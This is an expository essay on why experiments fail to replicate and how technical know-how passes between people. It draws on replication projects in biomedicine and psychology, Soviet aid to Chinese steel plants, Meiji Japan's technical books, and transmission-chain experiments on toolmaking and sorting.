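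A newer project, the Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative, avoided the bias towards famous papers by drawing its experiments from a random sample of Brazilian biomedical articles. It kept to three common methods: a test of how many cells in a dish are alive, a measurement of gene activity, and a maze that measures anxiety in rodents. It selected 20 experiments for each method and assigned each experiment to three laboratories. The first results appeared in 2025, and Bradford covered them in The Scientist (*Brazilian scientists evaluate reproducibility in biomedical research*). Between 15% and 45% of the experiments replicated, depending on the criterion, according to AcademicJobs' *Understanding the Scope of Reproducibility Issues in Brazilian Biomedical Labs*.

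The project's design makes it hard to tell why these replications failed. The organisers copied out whatever method the article gave and left the gaps blank, and each laboratory filled them from its own experience without knowing which article it was repeating. The organisers also wrote to the original authors but did not use their answers in the protocols. The project therefore measured how often a published description plus ordinary competence is enough to get the same result. It was enough less than half the time, even though the methods are routine and the organisers had chosen experiments that needed only commercially available materials. Unwritten skill is therefore less likely to be the main explanation than in the breast-cell case, but a dose or temperature missing from the article may still have caused failures.

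Replicators also make mistakes. After the first results appeared, the Brazilian team found errors in how it had compiled the data and revised the figures for 26 replications, 18% of the total.

### The experimenters' regress

Harry Collins called the underlying problem the experimenters' regress and set it out at length in *Changing Order* in 1985. His main example was the physicist Joseph Weber, who announced around 1970 that he had detected gravitational waves with large aluminium bars. Other groups built similar bars and found nothing. This could mean that their detectors were bad or that there were no waves strong enough to find. To tell whether a detector was good, physicists had to know already whether there were waves for it to detect, but they could only find that out with a good detector.

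The TEA laser avoided the experimenter's regress because everyone could see whether it worked. When people still disagree about whether an effect exists, a failed replication alone can't show whether the replicators lacked skill or the effect isn't real.

A little probability makes the problem clearer. Let *s* be the chance that a particular laboratory would find the effect if it were real, which depends on the laboratory's skill and on the size of its study. If false alarms are rare, then after one failure

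odds that the effect is real ≈ earlier odds × (1 − *s*).

If the replicators have a 0.9 chance of detecting a real effect (*s* = 0.9), one failure lowers the probability that the effect is real from 50% to about 9%. If *s* is 0.2, the probability falls only to about 44%. Both sides in a dispute can accept this formula and still disagree about the effect, because its defenders give the replicators a low *s* and critics give them a high one. The regress begins when the only evidence either side has about *s* is whether the laboratory found the effect.

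Repeating the experiment in more laboratories helps less than one might expect. Five failures by laboratories with an *s* of 0.2 would lower the probability to about 25%, but only if they fail independently. If all five use a protocol that omits the same detail, the other four failures add almost no evidence to the first.

Collins thought that scientists escape the regress by social means, such as judging who is trustworthy, as the Glasgow physicists did when they decided to believe the Moscow group. The philosopher and physicist Allan Franklin disagreed. He pointed out that Weber's critics had calibrated their bars by giving them small artificial pulses of energy, which the bars registered. Collins replied that calibration assumes the artificial pulse resembles a real wave, which was part of the dispute. He is right about the assumption, but it is a much narrower point to argue over than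 the competence of a whole laboratory, and it is reasonable to ask anyone who rejects it how the real signal differs.

Cell biologists have checks like this built into their work. For example, the replicators could use the requirement that 80% of the cells take up a gene to check whether they had carried out a step properly before they saw the final result. When they fell short, they could say that they had not tested the claim, and nobody had to argue about their skill.

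The regress is easiest to see when people change their minds about a method after learning the outcome. In one of the cancer replications, the team couldn't get all the original cell lines and proposed others from the same disease. Reviewers approved the plan without questioning the substitution. When the replication found no significant effect, reviewers argued that the different cell lines might explain the result. They also objected to the timing of one experiment, which was identical to the original's, and wanted the team to call the replication inconclusive. Errington and colleagues agreed that the cell lines might matter but refused, because somebody would have to test that idea first.

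### Tacit skill as an excuse

Bissell defended original authors in *The risks of the replication drive* (2013), a year before the breast-cell paper came out. She wrote that people in her own laboratory often need months, sometimes a year, to repeat its earlier experiments, even with the original authors down the corridor. She warned that an outsider who gives up after six months and announces a failure can damage a careful scientist's reputation. She thought replicators should first write, then phone, and finally visit the original laboratory or invite somebody from it, at their own expense. The drug company Amgen had confirmed only 11% of a set of important cancer papers, and she suspected the figure would have been much higher if it had sent people to the original laboratories.

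Her own examples only partly support this. In one, scientists at Genentech couldn't reproduce the shape of her cell colonies, even though they had worked in her laboratory and knew the method intimately. The skill had already passed to them. When the two groups exchanged materials, they found that the problem was the cells, which Genentech had bought from a cell bank and had changed as they multiplied. The same thing happened to another collaborator, whose group could not reproduce its own data. Visits would have helped to rule out technique as the cause, but these groups needed the right cells.

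Jason Mitchell, a psychologist at Harvard, argued in a 2014 essay that failed replications should carry no weight against a positive finding. There are countless ways to spoil an experiment, so he thought the most likely explanation of any failed replication was that the replicator bungled it. He compared a methods section to a cookbook. His own dishes never look as good as the photographs, but he doesn't conclude that the recipes are fraudulent. Roy Baumeister, a prominent social psychologist, suggested in 2016 that researchers once needed a certain flair to get results from very small groups of participants, but no longer do because they now recruit large samples.

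Mitchell's argument would protect every published effect, real or not. It also assumes that mistakes mostly hide true effects, when careless or selective work can just as easily produce false ones. The sapphire physicists had a physical reason to think their errors ran in one direction, but psychologists don't. The National Academies note that in many fields about 90% of published papers report a positive result, although most studies are too small to detect a real effect nearly that often. Researchers can produce positive results by stopping data collection when the results look good, or by trying several analyses and reporting only the one that works, and outsiders can't easily distinguish this from flair.

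Still, in some psychology replications the procedure may have mattered. In a well-known experiment from 1988, people found cartoons funnier when they held a pen between their teeth, which forces something like a smile. In 2016, 17 laboratories repeated the experiment and none found a significant effect. All 17 had filmed their participants, partly to check that they held the pen correctly. Noah and colleagues later randomly assigned people to sit with or without a camera, and found a significant effect without it (*p* = 0.01) but not with it (*p* = 0.85). The camera could therefore explain all 17 failures, although a significant result in one group and a non-significant one in the other does not establish that the groups differ.

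In another case, 31 laboratories tested whether describing a robber's face in words makes a witness worse at picking him out of a line-up. The organisers had accidentally changed the timing of one of the tasks. When they corrected it, the effect grew from about 4 percentage points to about 16. In a third case, Luttrell and colleagues randomly assigned people to two versions of a persuasion experiment that had failed to replicate in an earlier project. Only the version closer to the original worked. In all three cases, a careful reader could put the missing detail in an instruction sheet, and none of the fixes required a master's skill.

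If replications fail because they lack expert know-how, adding it should bring the effects back. Charles Ebersole and colleagues tested this in a 2020 project called Many Labs 5, using ten psychology studies from an earlier replication project. The original authors had objected to the replicators' plans for these studies before any data came in, and only one of the ten replications had produced a significant result. Ebersole's team revised the ten protocols, had experts formally review them, and ran the old and new versions in several laboratories each. A typical study had six or seven laboratories and about 1,280 participants.

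Effects are given as correlations, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The median was 0.37 in the original studies, 0.04 with the old protocols and 0.05 with the revised ones. By these medians, the experts' corrections closed about 3% of the gap between the original results and those from the old protocols. The overall difference between the two sets of protocols was 0.002 or 0.014, depending on the analysis method.

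Many Labs 4, which Richard Klein and colleagues published in 2022, randomised whether laboratories repeating a study had help from its original authors. The study tested terror management theory, which holds that people who have been thinking about their own death defend their culture more strongly. American students wrote about either death or watching television, then rated the writers of a pro-American and an anti-American essay. Some laboratories followed a protocol that the original authors had helped to design, while the others worked out their own from the published article. Across 17 laboratories and 1,550 participants after exclusions, neither group found the effect.

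Klein and colleagues admitted that their result couldn't show whether the original authors' help matters, because there was no effect for it to improve. Armand Chatard and two co-authors, responding to an earlier version, objected that some laboratories had recruited fewer people than the plan required. When they left those laboratories out, they reported, the effect appeared in the remaining ones that the original authors had advised. Julia Haaf and colleagues reran the analysis under many different rules for which data to include and found evidence against the effect under most of them. The dispute is another example of the regress, although this time it was over sample sizes, which anyone could check.

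Both projects passed advice along in writing, whereas the Glasgow physicists needed a Russian there in person, so the projects did not test that kind of teaching. But this is a weak defence of studies in which participants mostly read instructions and answer questions, because such studies require little manual skill from the experimenter. The original researchers had also made specific written objections to the earlier protocols, and the results hardly changed when Ebersole and colleagues acted on them.

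Psychologists still rely on tacit knowledge. In *Replication after Collins*, Brenninkmeijer, Derksen and colleagues (2026) observed current replication studies in psychology and compared them with what Collins and others had described in the 1970s and 1980s. They found researchers relying on skill, experience, judgement and feeling, and negotiating over what should count as the same experiment or the same result. Repeating somebody else's study made researchers reflect on these things, so Brenninkmeijer and colleagues liken them to ethnographers of their own science. This is good evidence that running a replication takes tacit knowledge, but an ethnography isn't designed to measure whether a lack of it makes replications fail.

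### Where missing know-how is a good explanation

The know-how explanation is most convincing when someone has found the missing detail and can make the result appear or disappear by changing it. The breast-cell laboratories could do this, as could the worm laboratories with their blue filter. Both worked with delicate living material in procedures with many steps, where a small early change can alter everything that follows. They also had a definite outcome to check, such as a cell count or a dead worm, so they could tell when they had fixed the problem. I expect the explanation to hold often in work of this kind, including a good share of the cancer experiments that stalled.

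Replicators' lack of skill is a poor explanation for failures where the procedure is simple, the original sample was small, and the effect shrinks towards zero in large studies that experts helped design. Much of the disputed social psychology is like this. For the ten studies in Many Labs 5, exaggerated original results are a far better explanation than unskilled replicators. The completed cancer experiments and the Brazilian ones fall somewhere in between, and nobody can yet say precisely how much each cause contributed to their failures.

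Authors who blame a failed replication on missing tacit skill can test that explanation. They can repeat the result themselves under a plan published in advance, then train a visitor and see whether the visitor gets it too. Neither they nor the visitor should know which samples had the treatment until the end. If the visitor succeeds and people working only from the paper do not, the skill is real, and the length of the visit measures how long it takes to pass on. Until somebody does this, a failed replication alone is weak evidence that expertise is slow to transfer.

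## Soviet steel plants in China and technical books in Meiji Japan

A failed replication can leave doubt about whether the original result was right. Industrial history mostly avoids this problem because the original is known to work. If a blast furnace runs well in Volgograd and a copy in China makes flawed steel, the people in China are missing something. In the 1950s, similar Chinese plants received different kinds of Soviet help, which lets economists separate the value of machines from the value of teachers. In the late nineteenth century, Japan put unusual effort into technical books.

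### The 156 Projects

In 1950 the Soviet Union signed a treaty of alliance with the new People's Republic of China. Over the next few years it helped China build heavy industry through a programme called the 156 Projects, although the final number was 139. The programme cost the equivalent of about 45% of China's 1949 GDP. Each project consisted of several plants, each meant to duplicate one in the Soviet Union.

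In *Technology Transfer and Early Industrial Development*, Giorcelli and Li (2026) followed the programme's 304 steel plants until 2000, using annual reports that China's Steel Association compiled for internal government use. The Soviet Union had promised these plants its best machinery, with blueprints, and experts who would train the staff for about three years. Engineers were to take classes in mathematics, physics and chemistry and attend lectures on technology, organisation and planning. Production supervisors would learn statistics, quality control and how to manage workers, and skilled technicians would learn to run the new machines.

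Almost everything arrived late. Soviet factories could not keep up with the orders, and fires, floods and railway accidents destroyed equipment meant for China. The experts often had to learn the new machines themselves before they travelled, and their interpreters took longer than planned to learn Chinese. In the meantime the plants started work with old Chinese equipment. Then the alliance broke down, and in July 1960 the Soviet Union suddenly withdrew its experts and stopped its deliveries. By then 98 of the steel plants had received both machines and training, 91 had received only machines, and 115 had received neither. (The 98 include nine plants whose experts left a few months early.)

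Three of the plants, at Baotou, Tangshan and Taiyuan, were meant to be copies of one plant in Volgograd. The furnaces for Baotou and Tangshan left the Soviet Union in 1957, but a fire destroyed the one for Taiyuan. A team of experts reached China in 1958 and trained the workers at Baotou, but had to go home before it could visit Tangshan. Gardner Clark, an American scholar of the steel industry, saw all three plants in the early 1960s. Baotou had systematic quality control and made good steel. Tangshan had modern equipment but produced an enormous amount of scrap, and its workers were "copying Soviet designs and products without thinking". Taiyuan was still using 1930s-type equipment.

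### Forty years of output

The comparison is fair only if Soviet delays, rather than anyone's judgment of which plants deserved help, determined what each plant received. Chinese planners would have found it hard to favour some plants over others, because Soviet factories built the machines for particular plants, the experts knew only particular machines, and even the interpreters had learned the vocabulary of one project.

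Giorcelli and Li also found no significant differences among the three groups in the value of the equipment each plant was due to receive, the planned delivery dates, the distance to coal, or the size and skills of the workforce. Output and productivity were similar too, and had followed the same trend for the previous five years. After 1960 the groups did not differ significantly in state loans, supplies of raw materials, or how severely the famine of 1959–61 hit their counties.

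Their statistical model is

log(output) = plant effect + year effect + *β* × machines + *γ* × training,

with separate values of *β* and *γ* for each year before and after the transfer. The plant effect removes permanent differences between plants, and the year effect removes anything that happened to all of them at once. *β* then compares plants that got only machines with plants that got nothing, and *γ* compares plants that also got training with plants that got only machines.

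For the first two years, the machine-only plants did not make significantly more steel than the plants with old Chinese equipment, probably because their staff struggled to operate the new machines. Their advantage reached 12.0% after seven years, then shrank and was no longer significant after 20 years. Training added 7.9% to output within two years, 19.1% within 20 years and 48.7% after 40 years. The plants used similar amounts of labor, iron and coke, so most of this increase came from higher productivity.

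These figures come from a command economy, where managers had reasons to exaggerate. Giorcelli and Li point out that the plants delivered their steel to other state firms, which could check the tonnage. Exports are a better check, because Western buyers had no reason to make the Soviet training look effective. After China began opening to foreign trade in 1978, the trained plants sold 33.9% more steel to Western countries than the machine-only plants did.

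The pattern also holds outside steel. Across all the industries in the programme, firms that had received training produced 41.5% more value added in 1985 than firms that had received only machines. The machine-only firms did no better than those that had received nothing.

### Why training outlasted the machines

Some of the training quickly improved work on the factory floor. The Soviet experts taught a sampling method that cut the time needed to test the chemistry of molten iron from 50 minutes to two, so workers could check quality during steelmaking instead of at the end. They had each shift inspect the machines before handing them over to the next. They also taught engineers to service equipment before it broke. Twenty years later, planned servicing's share of all maintenance was about 30 percentage points higher in trained plants than in machine-only plants. The trained plants also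 lost less time to breakdowns and scrapped less steel.

The trained engineers later replaced the Soviet machines. The furnaces had been among the best in the world in the 1950s, but they were obsolete by the late 1960s, when China could buy almost nothing from abroad. The trained plants developed their own version of the basic oxygen process, which blows oxygen through molten iron to remove carbon. They also adopted continuous casting, in which molten steel sets directly into long semi-finished pieces instead of in separate moulds. The experts had encouraged plants to set up research laboratories, and the trained plants opened schools for their technicians. Plants that had received only machines adopted the new methods no faster than plants that had received nothing. All three groups could keep a similar share of their profits for upgrades, but the trained plants may have had larger profits.

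The 48.7% is therefore a poor measure of how much of the original teaching survived. After 40 years, much of that teaching must have concerned machines the plants no longer used. The figure mostly reflects what the trained engineers, and the people they taught, later worked out for themselves.

The results also don't establish that the missing knowledge was tacit. Anyone could write down a sampling procedure or a maintenance schedule, and statistics and chemistry were already in textbooks. The machine-only plants had blueprints, but a blueprint shows how to build a furnace, not how often to service it. Much of the missing knowledge looks like a case of Collins's mismatched salience, since workers who had never seen a well-run plant would not have known what to ask for.

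The routines did not spread to the machine-only plants over the following decades. Giorcelli and Li found no evidence that Soviet-trained workers moved to those plants, and argue that trained engineers were too scarce for their own plants to spare. Competition did not force the machine-only plants to catch up either, because all 304 plants were still open and state-owned in 2000. Know-how did reach the trained plants' suppliers and customers, through courses the plants ran for them. Those firms produced 20.3% more than firms with links to machine-only plants. The 40-year gap between trained and machine-only plants may therefore be due as much to how China organised its economy as to how hard it is to learn to make steel.

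No plant in the experiment received training without Soviet machines, so nobody can tell how much the teachers would have achieved with the old Chinese equipment.

### North American Finns in Soviet Karelia

A generation earlier, the Soviet Union had itself imported expertise. In *The Effect of Western Technology on Soviet Industrial Development*, Markevich and Santavirta (2025) studied a scheme that brought more than 5,000 Americans and Canadians of Finnish origin to Soviet Karelia, on the Finnish border, on two-year contracts between 1931 and 1933. Many were experienced loggers, and others were mechanics, drivers or carpenters. The Soviet government wanted them to modernise the timber industry and teach local workers.

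The newcomers brought tractors, trucks, saws and thousands of Canadian axes. A few logging camps already had tractors but rarely used them because hardly anyone could drive or repair them. The North Americans ran a course for local foremen with 200 hours of theory and 600 hours of practice, or about 20 weeks of full-time work. Four instructors and a principal could take roughly 100 students at a time. By the end of 1935, about 500 people had qualified as junior forestry managers through the course.

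Markevich and Santavirta compared wood-processing enterprises near the North Americans' settlements with others, mostly in the neighbouring Northern Region, which had no such scheme. Output per worker rose by about 60% more near the settlements. The gain appeared in 1933 and lasted until the data end in 1938, although by then many of the foreigners had gone home and Stalin's purges had removed others. The foreigners never made up more than about 8% of the industry's workforce, so their own hard work cannot explain so large a gain.

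The authorities might have sent the foreigners to enterprises that were about to improve anyway. To deal with this, Markevich and Santavirta used the objections of the secret police, who wanted foreigners kept away from a strategic road, a harbour and a canal that prisoners were building. The objections affected where the North Americans settled but had little to do with the prospects of the local sawmill. Estimates based on these objections were larger than 60%, though less precise.

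How much an enterprise gained depended on local workers' literacy and language. In a district with average literacy, output per worker rose by 39%. Where the literacy rate was 11 percentage points higher, it rose by about 94%. The newcomers spoke Finnish, which Karelians could follow and most local Russians could not. In a district with average literacy but no speakers of Finnish or a related language, the estimated gain was about zero. The language result is less robust because it appears only when the analysis also accounts for literacy.

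The tools and the teachers arrived together, and Markevich and Santavirta say they cannot separate the effects of training and equipment. The language result is some evidence that teaching mattered, because an axe works equally well whatever language its user speaks. But this evidence is weak, since Karelia's Finnish leaders wanted to strengthen Finnish culture and may have favoured Finnish-speaking districts in other ways.

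### Japan learns to read about machines

Japan offers the best evidence that books can spread expertise. The United States forced the country to open to foreigners in 1854 and to trade in 1858, and the Meiji Restoration brought a reforming government to power in 1868. But manufactured goods stayed at about a quarter of Japan's exports until 1883, then rose to around 60% by 1896. In *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution*, Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein (2025) argue that the rise began when it did because Japanese people could finally read about Western technology in their own language.

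At first nobody could translate the books properly, because Japanese had no words for things like the railway or the telegraph. Ishikawa Masatatsu, who founded Japan's first cotton-spinning mill, worked from an English book he could not read. Someone had to translate it into Dutch for him, which took a year, and the mill opened 11 years after he started advising on the project.

The government set up an Institute of Barbarian Books to solve the problem. Its translators built new terms from Chinese characters that educated Japanese people already knew. The word for telegraph, *denshin*, combines the characters for "electric" and "message". The institute published a small English–Japanese dictionary in 1862, and a much larger one followed in 1871. Japanese had gained about 100 new words a year before the 1860s, and it gained more than 1,000 a year after the larger dictionary came out.

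This illustrates economists' point about codification, that a new field may need a vocabulary before anyone can write its manuals. The government also paid for many of the translations. Juhász and colleagues looked up the people who translated technical books between 1870 and 1885 and found that 74% of those they could identify were government employees. A private publisher had little reason to pay for such work when a rival could paraphrase it.

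Juhász and colleagues measured how much a person could read in each language by collecting library catalogue records for technical books in 33 languages. They counted books on industry, applied science, agriculture and commerce, and left out pure science and medicine. In 1870, 84% of the books were in English, French, German or Italian, while someone who read only Arabic had 71 books. Japan's national library held 706 technical books in Japanese from 1880 or earlier and 2,823 from 1890 or earlier, by which time only English and French had more.

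Most of these books were not translations. Japanese libraries list only 608 translated technical books up to 1900. The rest were presumably by Japanese authors, who must have learned about the technology from foreign books, foreign teachers or their own work.

### Which industries gained, and when

If books made the difference, the industries with the most to learn from them should have grown fastest. Juhász and colleagues estimated how much each industry had to learn by comparing summaries of all British patents from 1780 to 1852, a period that covers most of the Industrial Revolution, with 460 English technical manuals. The manuals were sorted by industry and dated mostly from the mid-nineteenth century.

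They turned each set of texts into a long list of numbers, one for every word or two-word phrase, with more weight on terms that appear in few documents. The similarity between the patents, *P*, and an industry's manuals, *M*, is

similarity = (*P* · *M*) / (|*P*| × |*M*|).

The numerator multiplies the two numbers for each term and adds the products, and the denominator corrects for the length of the texts. The score is 0 if the texts have no terms in common and 1 if they use the same terms in the same proportions. Textile yarn scored highest, at 0.146, because its manuals and the patents both mention spinning and steam engines often. Lead and spices scored below 0.01.

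Between 1880 and 1910, a Japanese industry that scored one standard deviation higher than another increased its exports about 12 percentage points a year faster, and its productivity grew 1.2 percentage points a year faster. The result held when Juhász and colleagues dropped textiles, looked only at manufacturing or used American patents instead. The scores account for only about 11% of the differences in export growth between Japanese industries.

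Across the other 36 regions in their data, industries with high scores tended to grow more slowly. Juhász and colleagues report that regions speaking English, French, German or Italian were an exception and resembled Japan, but the resemblance is weak. The effect in those regions was 7.8 percentage points higher than the −7.0 found in the remaining regions, which makes it less than one percentage point a year, compared with 12 in Japan. The researchers suggest that Japan gained more because it started later and had more to learn. That is plausible, but the comparison gives only modest support to the idea that books had the same effect everywhere.

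The timing is more persuasive. From 1875 to 1880, exports grew more slowly in Japan's high-scoring industries than in its low-scoring ones, as in most poor countries. The relationship reversed around 1890 and was clearly positive by 1895, soon after the number of technical books had caught up with the West's. By then Japan had been open to trade for 37 years, which makes it hard to attribute the change to free trade alone.

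Juhász and colleagues deliberately left the contents of Japanese books out of all of these calculations, because the government may have chosen to translate books for the industries it expected to succeed. As a result, they know which industries could have learned most from British technology, but not whether those industries learned it by reading.

### Foreign experts and other rival explanations

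Anything else that helped Japan absorb British technology would have favoured the same industries, and foreign teachers are the obvious candidate. A Japanese official who bought equipment abroad in the 1860s wanted to bring home a "live machine", meaning an instructor, with each piece of equipment. The government later hired 2,400 foreigners, who worked for a total of 9,506 person-years, or about four years each. It also paid for Japanese people to study abroad.

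Juhász and colleagues note that hiring peaked by 1875, long before manufactured exports took off. That rules out an immediate effect, but teaching takes time to show results. The government founded the Imperial College of Engineering in 1871, and Henry Dyer, a Scottish engineer, headed it. Its students learned in English from British manuals and spent long periods working in mines and other companies. People who studied there in the 1870s could have been running factories by 1890. If so, the timing fits foreign teaching as well as it fits technical books in Japanese, which these engineers didn't need because they could read the originals.

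Serguey Braguinsky's research on cotton mills, which Juhász and colleagues cite, suggests the same. In the 1890s, mills that employed at least one college-educated engineer were more productive than those without one, and they mixed their cotton differently. Better mills may have found it easier to hire engineers, so this does not prove that the engineers caused the difference.

In 1879, 58% of boys attended school, and by 1890, 91% were enrolled, so the number of readers was growing in the same decade as the supply of books. Juhász and colleagues argue that literacy changes too slowly to explain such a sudden turn in exports. But books and readers are of little use without each other, so it may not make sense to separate their effects.

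Still, foreign teachers are only part of the explanation. They spent more than half of their working time on schools and on the ministries that built infrastructure such as railways, telegraphs and waterworks. Too few were left to show every private mill how to spin cotton, but every mill could buy the same manual. Several large mills ran training schools for their workers, with textbooks translated mainly from the catalogues and instructions of Platt Brothers, a British maker of spinning machines.

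### What people learned from books and from teachers

China had technical books too, with about 1,000 in Chinese in 1950 and more than 30,000 by the early 1960s, after the government ordered large numbers of translations from Russian. Juhász and colleagues point out that Chinese incomes in 1961 were barely higher than in 1950, and blame Mao's policies, above all the Great Leap Forward. They conclude that technical books are necessary for industrial growth but not sufficient.

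The steel plants support the second half of that conclusion. They were all in the same country, under the same government, with the same national stock of books. The machine-only plants also had blueprints, but still lost their advantage within 20 years. Comparing the plants can't show whether books are necessary, because all of them had access to books.

The age of the technology probably explains much of the difference between the two countries. Japan was catching up with methods that British mills had used for decades, so British writers had had time to find out what a newcomer needed to know. The furnaces that the Soviet Union sent to China were so new that Soviet experts had to learn to run them before they could teach anyone. Nobody could yet have written a good manual, so people could learn only through a visit from someone who had worked with the furnace.

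The learners' education also differed. Japan's schools gave at least 40% of class time to scientific subjects. In Chinese factories in 1957, fewer than 35% of engineering and technical staff had studied beyond technical middle school. The Soviet experts therefore had to teach some of the physics and chemistry that readers need to know before they can use a manual. Workers in Karelia likewise gained more from their teachers in districts where more people could read.

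None of the three cases includes people who had good books but no teachers, or teachers but no good books. Ishikawa comes closest to learning from a book alone, and his mill took 11 years. The evidence therefore fits the view that books and teachers make each other more useful, but it doesn't prove that either is indispensable.

Soviet teachers raised a Chinese steel plant's output by 7.9% within two years, but the Soviet Union could not send teachers to most of the plants before its alliance with China collapsed. Japan's exports show no clear benefit from its technical books until about 30 years after the first dictionary. By then, however, any mill in the country could use the books without waiting for a foreign expert.

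## Passing toolmaking skill along a chain of learners

Economists could measure how much Soviet teaching raised steel output in China, but not how much of the teachers' skill was lost along the way, because nobody tested the teachers. Psychologists can measure that loss with a transmission chain, in which one person learns a task and teaches it to a second, who teaches it to a third, and so on. A chain of ten people is a small model of ten generations in a craft. If everyone takes the same test, the drop in score from one person to the next is the loss per handover. Frederic Bartlett introduced the method to study how memories change as people retell them, and *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) compares it to the game of telephone.

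### Five-minute lessons in stone flaking

In *Experimental evidence for the co-evolution of hominin tool-making teaching and language*, Morgan, Uomini and colleagues (2015) studied stone toolmaking, one of the oldest crafts. Around 2.5 million years ago, early human relatives began making cutting tools by striking sharp flakes off a lump of stone, called the core, with another stone. A good flake depends on where the blow lands and on the angle of the core's edge at that point, and neither is easy to see while someone else is striking.

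The researchers randomly assigned 184 University of St Andrews students to five conditions, each with six chains of up to ten people. A researcher trained in stone flaking taught the first student in each chain. Each student had five minutes to learn and up to 20 minutes to make as many good flakes as possible from one flint core, then taught the next person.

They collected all 6,214 pieces more than two centimetres across, judged whether each could serve as a cutting tool, and scored its quality based on its weight, diameter and length of cutting edge. The table gives their estimates for the first student in a chain. Every student had a core and a hammerstone to practise with, and each row adds to the help in the row above.

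| Help from the tutor | Total quality of flakes | Usable share of pieces | Chance that a strike produced a usable flake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished flakes to study | 13.0 | 55% | 3% |
| A demonstration, without interaction | 15.7 | 58% | 4% |
| Slower strikes, a better view, corrections to the student's grip | 15.4 | 72% | 6% |
| Gestures | 19.8 | 72% | 7% |
| Speech | 23.6 | 73% | 10% |

Students whose tutors could speak produced nearly twice the total flake quality of students who saw only finished flakes. Watching a tutor without any interaction made no clear difference on any measure. The estimates for gesture and speech overlap on each measure, but Morgan and colleagues found strong evidence across all six measures that speech was better.

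The benefit did not last, and by the fifth student in a chain, performance was similar in all five conditions. With spoken teaching, the chance that a strike produced a usable flake fell by 0.33 per position in the researchers' statistical model. If that figure is a change in log-odds, the usual scale for such a model, the odds fell by about 28% at each handover. The 10% chance for the first student would then fall to about 3% for the fifth, roughly the same as for the first student in chains where students saw only finished flakes. Performance in those chains did not decline, presumably because students learned so little from their tutors that there was little skill to lose.

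Morgan and colleagues also transcribed what the tutors said. Tutors further down the chain said less, and a smaller share of their advice was correct. Advice about the angle of the edge soon disappeared, while advice about the edge itself lasted longer. So earlier tutors had already put some of the lost knowledge into words. Five minutes was probably too short for students to understand the angle well enough to explain it to someone else.

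### Loss in other chains

In *Visuospatial information transfer and task self-assessment*, Wilks, Foster and colleagues (2025) measured a slower decline. They ran 54 face-to-face chains of five or six adults, partly to compare autistic and non-autistic people, and found no significant difference between them. The first person in each chain watched a video of someone twisting a 24-wedge puzzle toy into a dog shape, then showed the next person how to make it. At each handover, the share of wedges in the right place fell by about 3.4 percentage points, or a little under one wedge. People's ratings of their own performance did not fall. Most of them had never seen the original dog, so they could not tell how much theirs differed from it.

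A skill can change as it passes from person to person without getting worse. In *The neural underpinnings of repeated skill transfer in human cultural evolution*, Øhrn, Sjursen and colleagues (2025) had 15 people in two chains learn five knots from silent videos of the person before them. By the end of each chain, all but one of the knots had picked up at least one error. Yet nearly all the final knots still held, and one chain had found a shorter way to tie a noose.

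### What a 10% loss adds up to

Suppose each learner ends up with 90% of the teacher's skill. After *n* handovers, the share of the original skill that remains is

0.9ⁿ,

which is 59% after five handovers and 35% after ten.

Practice can stop the decline. Suppose each learner practises alone after the lesson and makes up a fifth of whatever skill is still missing. If the teacher has a share *s* of the original skill, the learner ends up with

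0.9*s* + 0.2 × (1 − 0.9*s*).

With practice, a chain that starts with a full expert would keep 77% of the skill after five handovers and 72% after ten, and would never fall below 71%. The loss levels off because practice restores more when more skill is missing. This assumes learners can find the missing parts by themselves, which is more likely for a steady hand than for a trick that nobody would think of.

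Choosing a good teacher can help even more. Suppose each teacher has three learners, who end up with 80%, 90% and 100% of the teacher's skill. The average loss is still 10%. If people pick their teachers at random, average skill falls to 35% after ten handovers. But if everyone learns from the best person in the previous generation, the average stays at 90% however long the chain is.

### Choosing whom to learn from

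In *Complex cognitive algorithms preserved by selective social learning in experimental populations*, Thompson, van Opheusden and colleagues (2022) tested the effect of choosing whom to learn from, with 3,450 people in 20 online populations. Each person saw six images and had to put them into a hidden order by comparing two at a time. If a pair was in the wrong order, the images swapped places. People earned more if they used fewer comparisons.

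The first generation worked alone. Each of the next 11 generations learned from demonstrations and written descriptions by people in the previous one. In ten of the populations, learners could see possible teachers' scores and choose whom to learn from. In the other ten, they could not see the scores.

Two methods became much more common than the rest. Selection sort compares the first image with each of the others, then the second with each of those after it, and so on. It always takes 15 comparisons. Gnome sort compares neighbouring images, moves backwards for as long as they keep swapping, and then returns to where that backward sweep began. It can take as few as five comparisons, but it is harder to describe, learn and use because the next step depends on the last result and the user has to remember where the sweep began.

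Gnome sort came to dominate eight of the ten populations in which learners could choose teachers by score. The easier selection sort dominated nine of the ten populations in which they couldn't. In the last four generations, the average score was 0.51 with that choice and 0.43 without it, compared with 0.33 for the people who had started alone. In a follow-up, people worked alone for 52 trials, the same number that four generations would have had in total. They did better than people with randomly chosen teachers but worse than people who had chosen their teachers by score.

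Good performance persisted in the populations where learners could choose teachers by score, even though only about 35% of people who learned from a high scorer became high scorers themselves. If each teacher had just one learner and nobody rediscovered the method, only about one chain in 200 would still have a high scorer after five handovers (0.35⁵ ≈ 0.005). With *k* learners per high scorer, the number of high scorers is multiplied by 0.35*k* in each generation, so three learners each are just enough to keep that number from falling. Choosing teachers by score sends more learners to the few people who have the skill, so it can preserve the skill without improving any single lesson.

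In a second follow-up, people passed on the complex methods mainly through demonstrations, although written descriptions also helped. This fits the physics cases, in which researchers learned far more from visits than from papers.

### When choice is not enough

*Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,155 participants collected points by moving through a network. The best routes began with several small losses, a strategy that only one person in 600 discovered in populations made up only of people. In 15 other populations, the first generation included three computer players that had learned the strategy in training. Later generations chose teachers by score. People in nine of these populations were still using the strategy in the fifth and last generation, but it died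 out in the other six.

Brinkmann and colleagues had no comparison group that learned from randomly chosen teachers. But in their computer simulation, the machines' discovery gave later generations a lasting advantage only when learners copied the best scorer. In an earlier chain experiment, reported in *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, an algorithm's solutions improved people's scores for a while, but later generations did not keep the gains.

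*Cognitive appeal promotes the persistence of inefficient solutions* (Saral, Singh and colleagues, September 2026) found a more serious limit. In the experiment, 480 people fed nine virtual plants with coloured nutrients. The best solution was to give each plant one blue nutrient, the cheapest kind. When all the plants were grey, scores started at around 660 and rose by about 17 points per generation over four generations. When the plants had colours, many people matched the nutrients to the plants' colours, which cost about five times as much as the best solution, and scores did not rise significantly.

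Learners chose the highest scorer about as often in both groups, 72% of the time with grey plants and 78% with coloured ones. But people with coloured plants tried fewer alternatives, so their successors had fewer good solutions to choose from. Thompson and colleagues' result therefore depends on somebody finding the better method and on learners being able to see its advantage in the scores.

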